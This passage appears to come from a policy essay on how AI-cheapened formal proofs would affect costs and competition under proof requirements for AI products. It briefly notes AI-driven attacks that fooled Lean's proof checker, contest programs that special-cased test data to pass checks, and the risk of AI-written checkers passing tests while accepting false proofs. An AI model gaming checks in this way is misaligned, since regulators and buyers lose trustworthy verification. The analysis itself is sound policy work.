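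Better proof search may not close this gap, because a short proof may depend on understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned only to pick the largest of a few numbers. Trying every input was always enough for a proof, but shorter proofs required knowing how the model computed its answer. For a model with billions of parameters, trying every input is infeasible and nobody has that knowledge.

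That leaves two options that supporters of proof requirements already favour. Developers can replace the network with conventional code, or keep it and verify the software that limits its actions. Either way, the proof is about ordinary software, and AI has made such proofs cheaper. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) take a similar view in *AI Security Priorities*. The experts they consulted ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance among priorities for AI security, and the report describes the aim of verification as preventing specific dangerous actions, such as an AI copying data out without permission. One contributor runs a company that sells tools for overseeing AI agents and could profit from this recommendation.

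AI could probably already remove most of the cost of proof search for a narrow property of that kind. There is no established cost for proving that a large neural network will never give harmful advice, so there is no baseline for measuring what AI would save.

### Checking that the specification means what people intend

Someone still has to decide what to prove. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) calls the difference between what users want and what a program does the "intent gap". Lahiri argues that checking specifications is the main bottleneck, because only the user can tell whether a specification is right, and wants partly automatic ways to measure a specification's quality, such as showing users a few test cases and asking which results they expect.

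Mathematicians have the same trouble even with short, precise statements. When AlphaProof Nexus attempted an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers, it proved a version that used one technical meaning of density, but the problem turned out to need another. Moalla and colleagues' system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which was proved in the early 2000s, because the formal version had left out a condition.

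The researchers discovered these mistakes through cheap proof search, so AI also removes some of the cost of checking a specification. When a proof or disproof is suspiciously easy, people know to recheck the statement. Tsoukalas and colleagues also required their system to prove simple test cases before attempting a conjecture about a sequence of numbers. If the formal definition gave the wrong first few terms, the tests would fail. A regulator could similarly require a proof that the specification forbids a list of known accidents and permits a list of harmless actions.

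Hickey instead has the AI simplify each theorem for human readers and prove that the original implies the simplified version. Readers may then learn less than the AI proved, but they can't be misled into believing it proved more. Before the work starts, another round of questions checks the human's request for contradictions and omissions. Once proving starts, no agent may weaken a statement to make it easier to prove.

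A proof requirement would especially need that last rule. The mathematicians wanted to know when they had written the wrong statement, but a developer whose product passes because of a loophole in the specification has a strong incentive not to report it. A more powerful prover also finds loopholes faster. As proof search gets cheaper, regulators may therefore have to spend more on reviewing specifications, which would offset some of the saving.

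Deciding what the specification should permit would be the larger expense for many AI products. Suppose a hospital buys an AI that orders medicines, and the specification forbids any dose above a published maximum. Doctors sometimes exceed that maximum for good reasons. Someone must choose whether to block those orders, list the exceptions or let a doctor override the rule, and each option puts different patients at risk. AI can set out the consequences, but the hospital's doctors and lawyers would still have to meet and agree on one.

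### Checking the world model against reality

The seL4 proofs show that a valid theorem can omit part of how a real machine behaves. Klein and colleagues proved that the kernel stops one program from learning another's secrets, but stated that the theorem covered very little about timing and that their model of the machine largely ignored caches, the small, fast memories inside a processor. In 2018, researchers disclosed Spectre and Meltdown, two families of attacks that steal secrets by measuring how long a processor takes to fetch data from its caches. No amount of proof search would have found these attacks in a model that included neither time nor caches.

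In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), a LessWrong essay, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs concern symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can be no better than the model that connects the two. He thinks this rules out most of what safety proofs are meant to achieve, because the threats that worry people most involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail or measure precisely enough at the start. A proof about a physical machine also requires inspections to show the buyer that the machine still matches its description. Dickson expected AI to improve models of the physical world substantially only when it was too late to help.

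Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic and leads development of a widely used software-testing tool, made a related argument in a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds objects to relying on verification alone because any proof about a system leaves out much of what makes it safe or unsafe.

Omohundro replied to Dickson that engineers can't prevent every physical failure, but can limit how likely failures are, how much damage they do and how easily an attacker can cause them. Suppose a component fails once in a thousand uses (p = 0.001). If a machine uses the majority output of three such components, and they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³, or about three in a million. A proof can combine many such figures into an upper limit on the whole machine's chance of failure.

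That calculation depends on p being right and on the components failing independently, and an attacker would try to make them fail together. Omohundro's approach works best for equipment that engineers can design to be predictable, such as chips, locks and DNA synthesis machines. Dickson's objection is strongest where the specification includes harm to people, because such a specification needs a theory of disease or injury that biologists don't yet have. The fall in proof prices since 2024 supports Omohundro's optimism about proof search but doesn't resolve Dickson's main concern, which was the models.

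To be 95% confident that a world model's failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p real-world trials without a failure, because (1 − p)ⁿ falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. A thousand-step proof would need an error rate of one in a million per step for a 99.9% guarantee, and confirming that rate takes about 3 million failure-free trials. If a warehouse robot needs a minute for each trial, one robot would take almost six years, and 100 robots would take three weeks. Simulated trials are much faster, but a simulation is itself a world model that someone has to check.

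A developer with a large fleet can collect these trials during normal business, while an entrant has to pay for them. So cheaper proofs could give incumbents a bigger relative advantage in this part of the work, unless developers pool their test results or the specification leaves out claims that need so many trials.

### Proving it again after a change

The seL4 team also recorded what happened when they changed a program they had already verified.

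| Change to seL4 | Size of the change | Work to prove it again |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | About a day's programming | 2–3 days |
| New command combining existing ones | A day's design and programming | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, memory tables and address spaces | 37% more code in the prototype, 12% changed | 1.5–2 person-years |
| New kind of single-use access right | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |

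The access right required a lot of work because it broke assumptions that many other parts of the proof relied on. A developer therefore can't use the number of changed lines to predict how much work a change will require. Lean's designers were reacting to a similar problem with de Moura's earlier tool, Z3. It found thousands of defects at Microsoft, but minor edits to a program could break proofs about the whole program, according to slides from Lean (2026).

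AI should be able to take over much of this work, because the old proof serves as a guide and the checker identifies each step that no longer holds. The hardest decisions come earlier, when the definitions are chosen. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, a practitioner writes that the most frustrating part of using Lean is more often a wrong definition than a single theorem. The user discovers the mistake later and has to choose between several complicated ways of rebuilding everything that depends on that definition. An AI can do the rebuilding, but it may need an expert to recognise that the definition was wrong.

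The provers also change quickly. Mistral released its first Leanstral in March 2026 and retired it at the end of June (Mistral AI, *Leanstral*, 2026). Retiring a prover needn't invalidate its proofs, but a regulator that accredited provers as well as checkers would make developers wait needlessly for approval of each new model.

AI can't remove the need to revise the specification and the world model when a product gains a new use, such as when a chatbot starts to handle payments. A company that only makes the same product faster doesn't need to revise them.

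### What would remain of the bill

Suppose a specialised developer's proof costs $10 million, 70% of it for proof search, and AI makes search 100 times cheaper. Search then costs $70,000 instead of $7 million, and the total falls by 69%, to $3.07 million. Almost all of the remaining cost is for specification and modelling. Making search 1,000 times cheaper instead would save only another $63,000.

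If the search for a proof makes up a fraction s of the total cost and becomes k times cheaper, the new total is 1 − s + s/k of the old one. For a product whose specification is hard to agree on and whose surroundings are hard to model, search might be only 20% of the cost. Making search 100 times cheaper would then cut the total by just under 20%.

Each developer may not have to pay all of the remaining $3 million. The table divides the same bill between work that a public body could publish and work specific to one product. All the figures are invented.

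| Part of the bill | Before AI | Search 100 times cheaper | Common parts also free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof search | $7 million | $0.07 million | $0.07 million |
| Specification | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $0.3 million |
| World model | $1.8 million | $1.8 million | $1 million |
| Total | $10 million | $3.07 million | $1.37 million |

All developers could share specifications for common properties, models of standard equipment, test cases that show whether the specifications work, results of physical tests on the equipment, and libraries of earlier proofs. Building on an earlier proof can save a lot of work. Once the seL4 team had proved that the code followed its specification, proving that programs couldn't alter data without permission took 7.4 person-months. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving this directly from the code would have taken about ten times as long.

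Each developer would still have to pay for rules about its own product, models of its customers' premises, trials of its own equipment and the search for its own proof. It would also need someone who understands all this. If Hickey's experience is typical, a firm could replace a team of proof writers with one or two specialists, but a firm that needed only a small part of a specialist's time would have to employ a whole one or contract the work out.

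The specialised market in the earlier examples supports ten firms without the rule. If firms had to pay these bills every year, it would support about five at $10 million, between seven and eight with cheap search, and between eight and nine if the common parts were also free. AI and public specifications together could therefore prevent most, but not all, of the harm to competition in this example.

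How often a product's purpose changes matters as much as the price of search. Suppose a developer makes ten releases and needs a completely new proof for each, while the specification and world model stay the same. AI cuts the total cost by 95%, from $73 million to $3.7 million. If every release also needs a new specification and world model, AI cuts the cost from $100 million to $30.7 million. A company that keeps improving one medical device would be much closer to the first case, while a start-up still working out what its product is for would be closer to the second.

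## Who would own the provers and the approved tools

An entrant gets these savings only if it can use a good AI prover (an AI system that searches for proofs) and the regulator accepts the result. An incumbent that owned the best prover, or influenced the list of approved tools, could charge its rivals for compliance or delay them. Some of the tools are already free to everyone, while others belong to a single company.

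### Free checkers that someone has to maintain

Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, are open source, so nobody can charge a developer for permission to check a proof. According to slides from Lean, anyone can write a separate checker and submit it to a public site, where disagreements between checkers expose bugs. If Lean's maintainers ever closed the project, users could carry on from the last open version.

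The maintainers work for a nonprofit with 20 engineers, founded in 2023 with a five-year plan and mostly philanthropic money. A legal duty to supply proofs would probably outlast that plan. Some of the work is also urgent. In September, seven weeks after the July fix, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) announced that AI-driven attacks on the kernel had found three more faults that could let false proofs through.

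Large companies already influence what gets built. CSLib, a Lean library for computer science, would probably matter more to AI developers than most of Mathlib. Five of the six people the slides list on its steering committee have posts at Amazon or Google DeepMind. These companies verify a lot of their own software, so they employ many of the people qualified to serve on it. The committee can't stop anyone from copying the library, but it can influence which definitions the library covers first.

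Checking a proof can also take a bigger computer than a small developer owns. When Anthropic asked a mathematician to examine its AI-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of Lean. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the check could go ahead only after Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Renting such a machine is a minor expense, at roughly $10 an hour, but a regulator should not have to borrow its equipment from the company under review.

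Proofs also need upkeep because the language they are written in changes. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse CLEVER, a set of 161 programming tasks published in 2025, but only 143 translated to a newer version of Lean. A developer with a certificate from an older version might have to repair its proof before building anything on it, even if its product hadn't changed.

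### How far open provers lag behind

The strongest prover in that study was available to paying customers. Ganguly and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, built EasyProver around Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 without training the model further. The table compares it with systems that anyone can download. "Solved" includes disproofs in EasyProver's column, but for the three sets of programming tasks, the open column counts only proofs.

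| Benchmark | Solved by an open system | Solved by EasyProver |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench (competition mathematics) | 89% | 99.6% |
| VERINA (programming tasks) | 69% | 100% |
| AlgoVeri (classical algorithms) | 62% | 100% |
| CLEVER (programming tasks) | 54% | 79% |

The open results date from March 2026 for programs and June for mathematics, while EasyProver's date from October, so the table may overstate the gap between models of the same age. The open mathematics result comes from *Goedel-Architect* (2026), which drafts a plan of intermediate statements and then proves them in parallel. It solved 89% of the problems when an informal proof guided the plan on harder ones, and 76% without that guidance. In late October, Moalla and colleagues' system, also built on an open-weight model, solved only one more problem than *Goedel-Architect*'s 89%, so age alone doesn't explain the gap in mathematics.

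Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, tested the closed Claude Opus 4.7 and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 under the same conditions on 40 statements from Iris, a framework for proofs about programs that run several tasks at once. Both models proved all 40. Claude finished in under two hours and never needed more than three retries, while Kimi took about seven times as long and sometimes needed as many as 24.

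Those 40 proofs were short. Elsewhere in Iris, Kimi often failed when a proof was longer than about 50 lines, even after 30 retries, while Claude completed proofs of more than 200 lines. A developer that relied on open provers could therefore find most of a long proof quickly and then get stuck on a few difficult steps.

Closed provers still have trouble with some realistic programs. Ganguly and colleagues also generated new statements about programs translated from the programming language Rust, which had complications such as overflowing numbers and changing memory. EasyProver proved 53% of a sample of 2,000 within 30 minutes each. Some of the remaining statements may have been false, so 53% is a lower limit on the share of true statements it proved. A small improvement in a prover could decide which products get a proof on time.

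The best provers may not be for sale. The 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI posted in October 2026, about 45% of them with Lean code, came from a model that outsiders couldn't use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the company is working to release the model responsibly. The published files are weaker evidence about formal proof than they appear, because Xena reports that, of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result.

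Mathematicians have already complained about unequal access. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes an advisory group that wanted everyone to have the same access and objected to OpenAI's delay in releasing further work, which the company had asked selected scientists to lead. Waiting a month for such a release may keep a mathematician from publishing first, but a start-up could lose a month's sales if it had to wait that long for a prover.

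### What the owner of a better prover could do

Suppose a start-up's product would earn $200,000 a week in profit. An incumbent's prover would find the necessary safety proof in two weeks, while an open one would take seven times as long, or 14 weeks. Waiting the extra 12 weeks would cost the start-up $2.4 million, so the incumbent could charge up to that amount on top of whatever the open search would have cost. If no open prover could find the proof, the incumbent could demand most of the product's lifetime profit. Competition between two sellers of equally good provers would push the price well below either limit. (The profit is invented, and the factor of seven comes from Kan and colleagues' short proofs.)

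At present, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to sell general-purpose models, which can also write proofs. To withhold a model from a small rival, a company would have to identify that rival among millions of customers. It could more easily keep its newest model in-house for six months and use it to write safety proofs for its own products first. The company might have other reasons for the delay, such as fear of misuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell which reason mattered.

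Companies have cut off competitors before. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced the coding start-up Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than a week's notice, amid reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Two months later it cut off OpenAI for violating Anthropic's terms of service, but said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Governments can interrupt access too, as US export controls did in June 2026 for Anthropic's newest models.

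In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. It is unclear whether such terms would stop an AI start-up from buying a safety proof. OpenAI barred using outputs to develop competing models, and proving something about a finished model arguably isn't developing it. Anthropic more broadly barred using its service to build a competing product. If a product can't legally go on sale without a proof, producing the proof could count as part of building it.

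The restriction would matter more if Tegmark and Omohundro were right that developers will have AI rewrite neural networks as conventional code. The AI's output would then include the competing product as well as the proof. The same terms would also restrict a start-up that trained its own prover on proofs from a closed model. Legislators could void any contract term that prevents a developer from using a commercial AI system to meet a proof requirement. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations suggests that at least one developer could accept such a rule.

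A prover usually has to read a program to prove something about it, so an entrant that used a competitor's service would also be sending that competitor its code, and often its plans. The contract would normally limit what the competitor could do with them, but the entrant couldn't easily check whether the competitor complied. Zero-knowledge proofs don't solve this problem, because they hide the program from whoever checks the proof but not from the prover. An entrant could avoid the problem by running an open-weight prover on its own machines.

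### Why an older prover may be good enough

A checker gives the same answer whoever found the proof, so a start-up doesn't need the best prover if a year-old open one can find a valid proof. More computing can also make up for a weaker model. Mistral AI tested its open-weight prover on the 672 PutnamBench problems with different limits on how much text it could produce in each attempt. The prover solved 244 problems at 200,000 tokens, 493 at 1 million and 587 at 4 million. Returns diminish, since quadrupling the limit in the last step added only 94 problems. But an entrant that can wait longer for proofs can do a lot to make up for a weaker prover before it has to buy anything from a competitor.

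A developer can also combine provers. Suppose a safety proof needs 1,000 intermediate statements and an open prover finds 990. The developer could rent a closed model or hire a specialist for the other ten, and the checker would accept the combined proof. Breaking the proof into smaller steps also helps. When Kan and colleagues moved some material to a second proof language, which broke it into smaller steps, Claude's first-attempt success rate rose from 76% to 90%. The two languages differ in other ways, so smaller steps may not explain all of the improvement.

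Not all strong provers belong to large AI developers. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) describes AxiomProver, a start-up's system that has sometimes solved an open research problem on its own in about 24 hours. In October the start-up announced a complete Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics, after 24 days of work with AI agents.

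These replies work well for narrow properties of ordinary software, which open provers can often handle already. They are less reassuring if legislators set a specification that only the newest closed models can prove a product meets. A regulator could guard against this by requiring that, before the duty takes effect, an openly available prover has shown that at least one realistic product meets the new specification. The rule would start later, but no incumbent could begin with a monopoly on compliance.

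### Libraries that don't yet cover the subject

A free prover is much less useful without definitions and earlier results to build on. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that a search of Mathlib's roughly 182,000 theorems and lemmas found 13 on numerical methods, the techniques computers use to approximate calculations with real numbers. Rounding errors in these calculations can accumulate, which matters for anything from a robot arm to a neural network.

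They are building an open library to fill the gap, and tested how much it helps. An AI agent attempted each of 60 proofs from research papers three times with the library and three times without it. The agent needed less time and fewer tokens with the library when relevant results were available, and saved the most when it could use at least two substantial results. With no such result, searching the library slightly increased the resources it used. So the library would help an entrant in a well-covered field, but might not help one with an unusual product.

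Filling such gaps has become fairly cheap. Fountoulakis and colleagues estimate that translating selected results from an advanced textbook takes two or three months and $2,400 to $3,600 in AI subscriptions. Paying by usage could cost about $70,000 for a month of continuous work. Neither figure includes people's time, and people still have to check that the formal definitions match the book's.

Open-weight models could do some of this work. In a trial on 11 pages of a probability textbook, the open DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced substantial proofs, but it left one claim unproved and some definitions needed qualification. OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Sol was more careful and proved that claim after people clarified the statement. Fountoulakis and colleagues warn that the two models worked under different procedures, so the trial doesn't show which is better.

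In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics but fear that a rushed one would do lasting damage. For example, Xena reports that the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions in an AI-generated library, and that nobody has yet claimed to have checked them all. If a safety specification relied on definitions like these, the people who best understood them might work for the company whose AI wrote them.

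World models need even more maintenance after publication. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that nobody can permanently certify that a model of an open, changing environment includes everything that matters, because that would require anticipating every future change. Certification may be possible for a bounded subject, such as a particular property of a hardware design. So a public body could publish a model of a chip and rarely revise it, but a model of hospital practice would need continual updating. If an incumbent with thousands of hospital customers did the updating, it would see each change before its rivals did.

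Whoever owns a specification could also charge people to read it. Private organisations write many technical standards that laws refer to, and often sell the text. Courts have begun to limit this. In 2023 a US appeals court allowed a nonprofit to post standards that had become part of the law, and in 2024 the European Court of Justice ruled that the public must have access to certain standards behind EU product rules. For safety proofs, the simplest solution would be a government-published specification with a licence that lets anyone copy and adapt it.

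### What it costs to get a free tool accepted

The aviation standard DO-330, published in 2011 alongside the flight-software standard DO-178C, covers tool qualification, the process of showing that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. A tool needs qualification if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output.

The requirements depend on the harm a faulty tool could do. A code generator might put an error into an aircraft, so for the most critical software its makers must develop it about as carefully as the flight software itself. A tool that only looks for errors can at worst miss one, so its requirements are lighter.

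By this logic, an AI prover would need no qualification, because the checker verifies everything the prover produces. The checker would need qualification, as would any program that translates the developer's code into the proof language, since a faulty translation could lead to a valid proof about a different program. Ganguly and colleagues used an open tool called Aeneas to translate Rust programs into Lean, then ran both versions on the same inputs to look for differences. Of the 2,356 programming problems they attempted, 2,045 passed every stage, though they had already excluded features the tools couldn't handle.

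Qualifying a tool is expensive even if the tool is free, because the user must specify what it relies on the tool to do and show that the tool does it in the user's own setting. Approval covers a particular project, and although the user can reuse the evidence for the next one, it has to examine any change in the tool or its setting. Commercial vendors often sell the necessary tests and documents as a kit. With an open tool, the first company that needs approval may have to produce them itself. It has no obligation to share them, so a later entrant may have to pay for evidence that its rival already has.

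Approved tools needn't be prohibitively expensive. The German company Ferrous Systems took the open-source Rust compiler, had an outside body qualify it in 2023 for use in cars and industrial equipment, and published the source code. At launch, it charged about €240 a year per user for the qualified version, called Ferrocene. The fees spread the cost of qualification across many customers and give Ferrous Systems a reason to qualify new releases. A regulator would still need to make sure that a competitor could qualify the same compiler. Otherwise, Ferrous Systems might raise its price.

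Tests alone would be a poor basis for qualifying AI-written tools. Fountoulakis and colleagues re-examined the five highest-ranked programs from a 2026 contest for fast matrix calculations, in which some participants had used AI coding agents. All five had passed the contest's accuracy tests, but each failed on some new inputs from the same generator, and the winner failed on 155 of 1,050. Four of the five contained special code for recognising patterns in the test data. If AI wrote a proof checker and the regulator published its acceptance tests, the checker could pass them and still accept a false proof.

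Proof checkers would also need frequent updates. Aircraft developers can keep the same version of a tool for years, but a regulator can't leave a proof checker in use once attackers know how to fool it. If every repair needed a new year-long approval, developers would have to choose between an approved checker with a known fault and an unapproved one that has been repaired. The regulator could avoid this by creating a fast procedure for security fixes and paying for requalification itself. It would need a reliable checker anyway, and entrants would no longer depend on large users to pay.

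### The encryption module that small vendors could reuse

US federal agencies that encrypt sensitive information must use a module validated under the FIPS 140 standard. Validation by an accredited laboratory takes months and may cost more than a small vendor can afford. OpenSSL is a free encryption library whose developers had one module validated. Any vendor could then build that module into a product, instead of having its own validated, by following the official instructions exactly.

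The first validation took about five years, and its early sponsors included HP and a US military programme for medical supplies. The government issued a certificate in January 2006, revoked it that July and restored it in February 2007. People involved in the project blamed some of the trouble on complaints from companies that sold competing products. Once the certificate was secure, the module became popular with vendors because it spared them a separate validation.

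Keeping the module up to date was harder. In 2013 the maintainers learned that one of its random-number generators didn't work at all, although it had passed the official tests. They decided not to repair it, partly because changing a validated module was slow and expensive, and partly because experts already suspected that this type of generator contained a backdoor. In 2014 researchers found Heartbleed, a serious bug in a part of OpenSSL outside the validated module. The foundation that supported OpenSSL then disclosed that it received only about $2,000 a year in donations and relied on commercial contracts for the rest of its income. Large technology companies soon pledged money for full-time developers.

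The shared module still fell behind the rest of OpenSSL. A major new version of OpenSSL, released in 2016, couldn't use the module. Free support for the last compatible version ended in December 2019, but the government didn't validate a replacement module until August 2022. In the meantime, a vendor could pay for extended support, buy a commercial module or get its own validated, all of which were easier for a large firm. Five companies, including Oracle and VMware, sponsored the new module.

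A validated proof checker would face the same risk. Many firms benefit when somebody renews a shared approval, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay. The OpenSSL module survived because some large users eventually needed it enough to fund it. If the large users of a proof checker were incumbents with their own approved alternatives, they might not fund the shared one.

### Free certificates for websites

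Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit service, used a permanent budget to solve a similar problem. A website needs a certificate before browsers will accept an encrypted connection to it, and most site owners used to have to buy one and install it by hand. Let's Encrypt has issued certificates free and automatically since 2015. Its founding sponsors included Mozilla, Cisco, Akamai and the Electronic Frontier Foundation.

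By its own figures, Let's Encrypt served about 46 million websites in June 2017 with 11 full-time staff and a budget of $2.61 million. By early 2020 it served nearly 192 million with 13 staff and a budget of $3.35 million. The annual cost per website fell from 5.7 cents to 1.7 cents. Over the same period, the share of web pages loaded over an encrypted connection rose from 58% to 81%, though browsers also helped by warning users about unencrypted sites.

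Let's Encrypt is cheap to run because a program can check what it certifies, which is only that the applicant controls the website's address. It doesn't investigate whether the owner is honest, and fraudulent sites have obtained certificates. A proof requirement with a narrow specification could work similarly, but if a person had to judge each product, the cost per user would not fall by 70% in three years.

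Let's Encrypt's free certificates were useful only if browsers and operating systems trusted them. Browsers and operating systems keep lists of trusted authorities, and a new authority may wait years to get onto all of them. Let's Encrypt was able to start because IdenTrust, an established authority, vouched for its certificates. The major lists did not all accept it directly until 2018. An open proof tool might need similar help from an established organisation while regulators in different countries decided whether to accept it.

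The wide use of Let's Encrypt also made its mistakes harder to correct. In 2020 it discovered that a bug had affected about 3 million active certificates, and industry rules gave it only days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million and delayed the rest, because cutting off so many websites would have harmed their users. If thousands of developers relied on one proof tool and it had a bug, a regulator could likewise have to choose between rejecting the affected proofs immediately, which would disrupt users, and leaving them in force for longer. Let's Encrypt does at least use an open protocol, so a website can switch to another issuer without much work.

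Let's Encrypt is a less encouraging precedent for AI because its main sponsors wanted a more secure web and did not depend on selling certificates. Large AI developers might well sponsor shared tools for security, but they would be less likely to fund tools that made it cheap to compete with them. Public money or a compulsory levy would be safer than relying on their donations.

### Carrying a proof from one organisation to another

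ARIA has not settled how to maintain, document and govern its open tools after 2027. In the programme's plan, Ammann also asks how organisations can rely on one another's proofs. A regulator that didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the product on sale.

Digital fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file's contents, can solve part of this problem. The certificate would name the exact program, specification, world model and checker, and give a fingerprint for each. Changing one character in a file would change its fingerprint, so a buyer could confirm that the files matched the certificate, though not that the program ran on the kind of machine described in the world model. The buyer would also need to know how the developer turned the verified code into the delivered program, because a faulty compiler could add an error after the proof.

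Moving a proof between countries would be harder if their regulators approved different checkers or definitions. A developer might have to prove the same property twice, and an incumbent could spread the cost of the second proof over far more sales than an entrant could. Regulators could agree to accept any proof that passed two independent checkers from a common list, provided they also accepted the same specification. Ammann suggests zero-knowledge proofs and supply-chain security as starting points for making proofs portable without exposing private information, but says adapting them will take more work.

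### Chip makers as gatekeepers

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's rule, the companies that make AI chips would have to build the check into their hardware. Nvidia, which dominates this market, agreed in 2025 to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google designs its own chips and trains its own models on them. Either company could have a financial interest in which developers' programs ran smoothly on its chips.

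The conflict would be mild if a chip accepted every valid proof, but a chip may be unable to check large proofs itself. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed far more memory than the small security processor inside a chip is likely to have. A larger computer might instead check the proof and attach a digital signature, and the chip would verify only the signature. Whoever held the signing key would then decide which programs could run, and a company with a valid proof could still be refused a signature.

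Personal computers offer a precedent. Since 2012 most new PCs have used Secure Boot, which checks a signature before the operating system starts. Manufacturers installed Microsoft's keys, so many makers of Linux, a free rival to Windows, asked Microsoft to sign their start-up software, for which it charged $99. Microsoft initially required manufacturers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn off the check, but forbade this on Windows devices with ARM processors. Linux survived, but it depended on a competitor's cooperation to start easily on new PCs.

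Owners couldn't be allowed to turn off a safety check on an AI chip, so the rules for signing would have to be stricter. Several independent bodies could hold keys, with a duty to sign any program whose proof passed the public checker. Or the large computer could produce a cryptographic proof that it had run the checker correctly, short enough for the chip to verify without relying on a signer. Methods for this exist, but producing a cryptographic proof for a safety proof millions of lines long could itself require a lot of computing.

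Control over updates would give chip makers more power. After a fault like those in Lean's kernel, every covered chip would need a new checker or a list of withdrawn certificates. The maker could delay updates for older chips to sell more new ones, which would hurt start-ups that rely on second-hand or rented chips. A law could require makers to support old chips for a fixed number of years and to accept updates from the regulator.

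The rule could also create a barrier to entry in the chip market. Before selling its first chip, a new chip maker would have to design a secure checking system and persuade the regulator that nobody could bypass it. An open, government-funded design that any manufacturer could copy would reduce this work, though each manufacturer would still have to show that it had built the design correctly.
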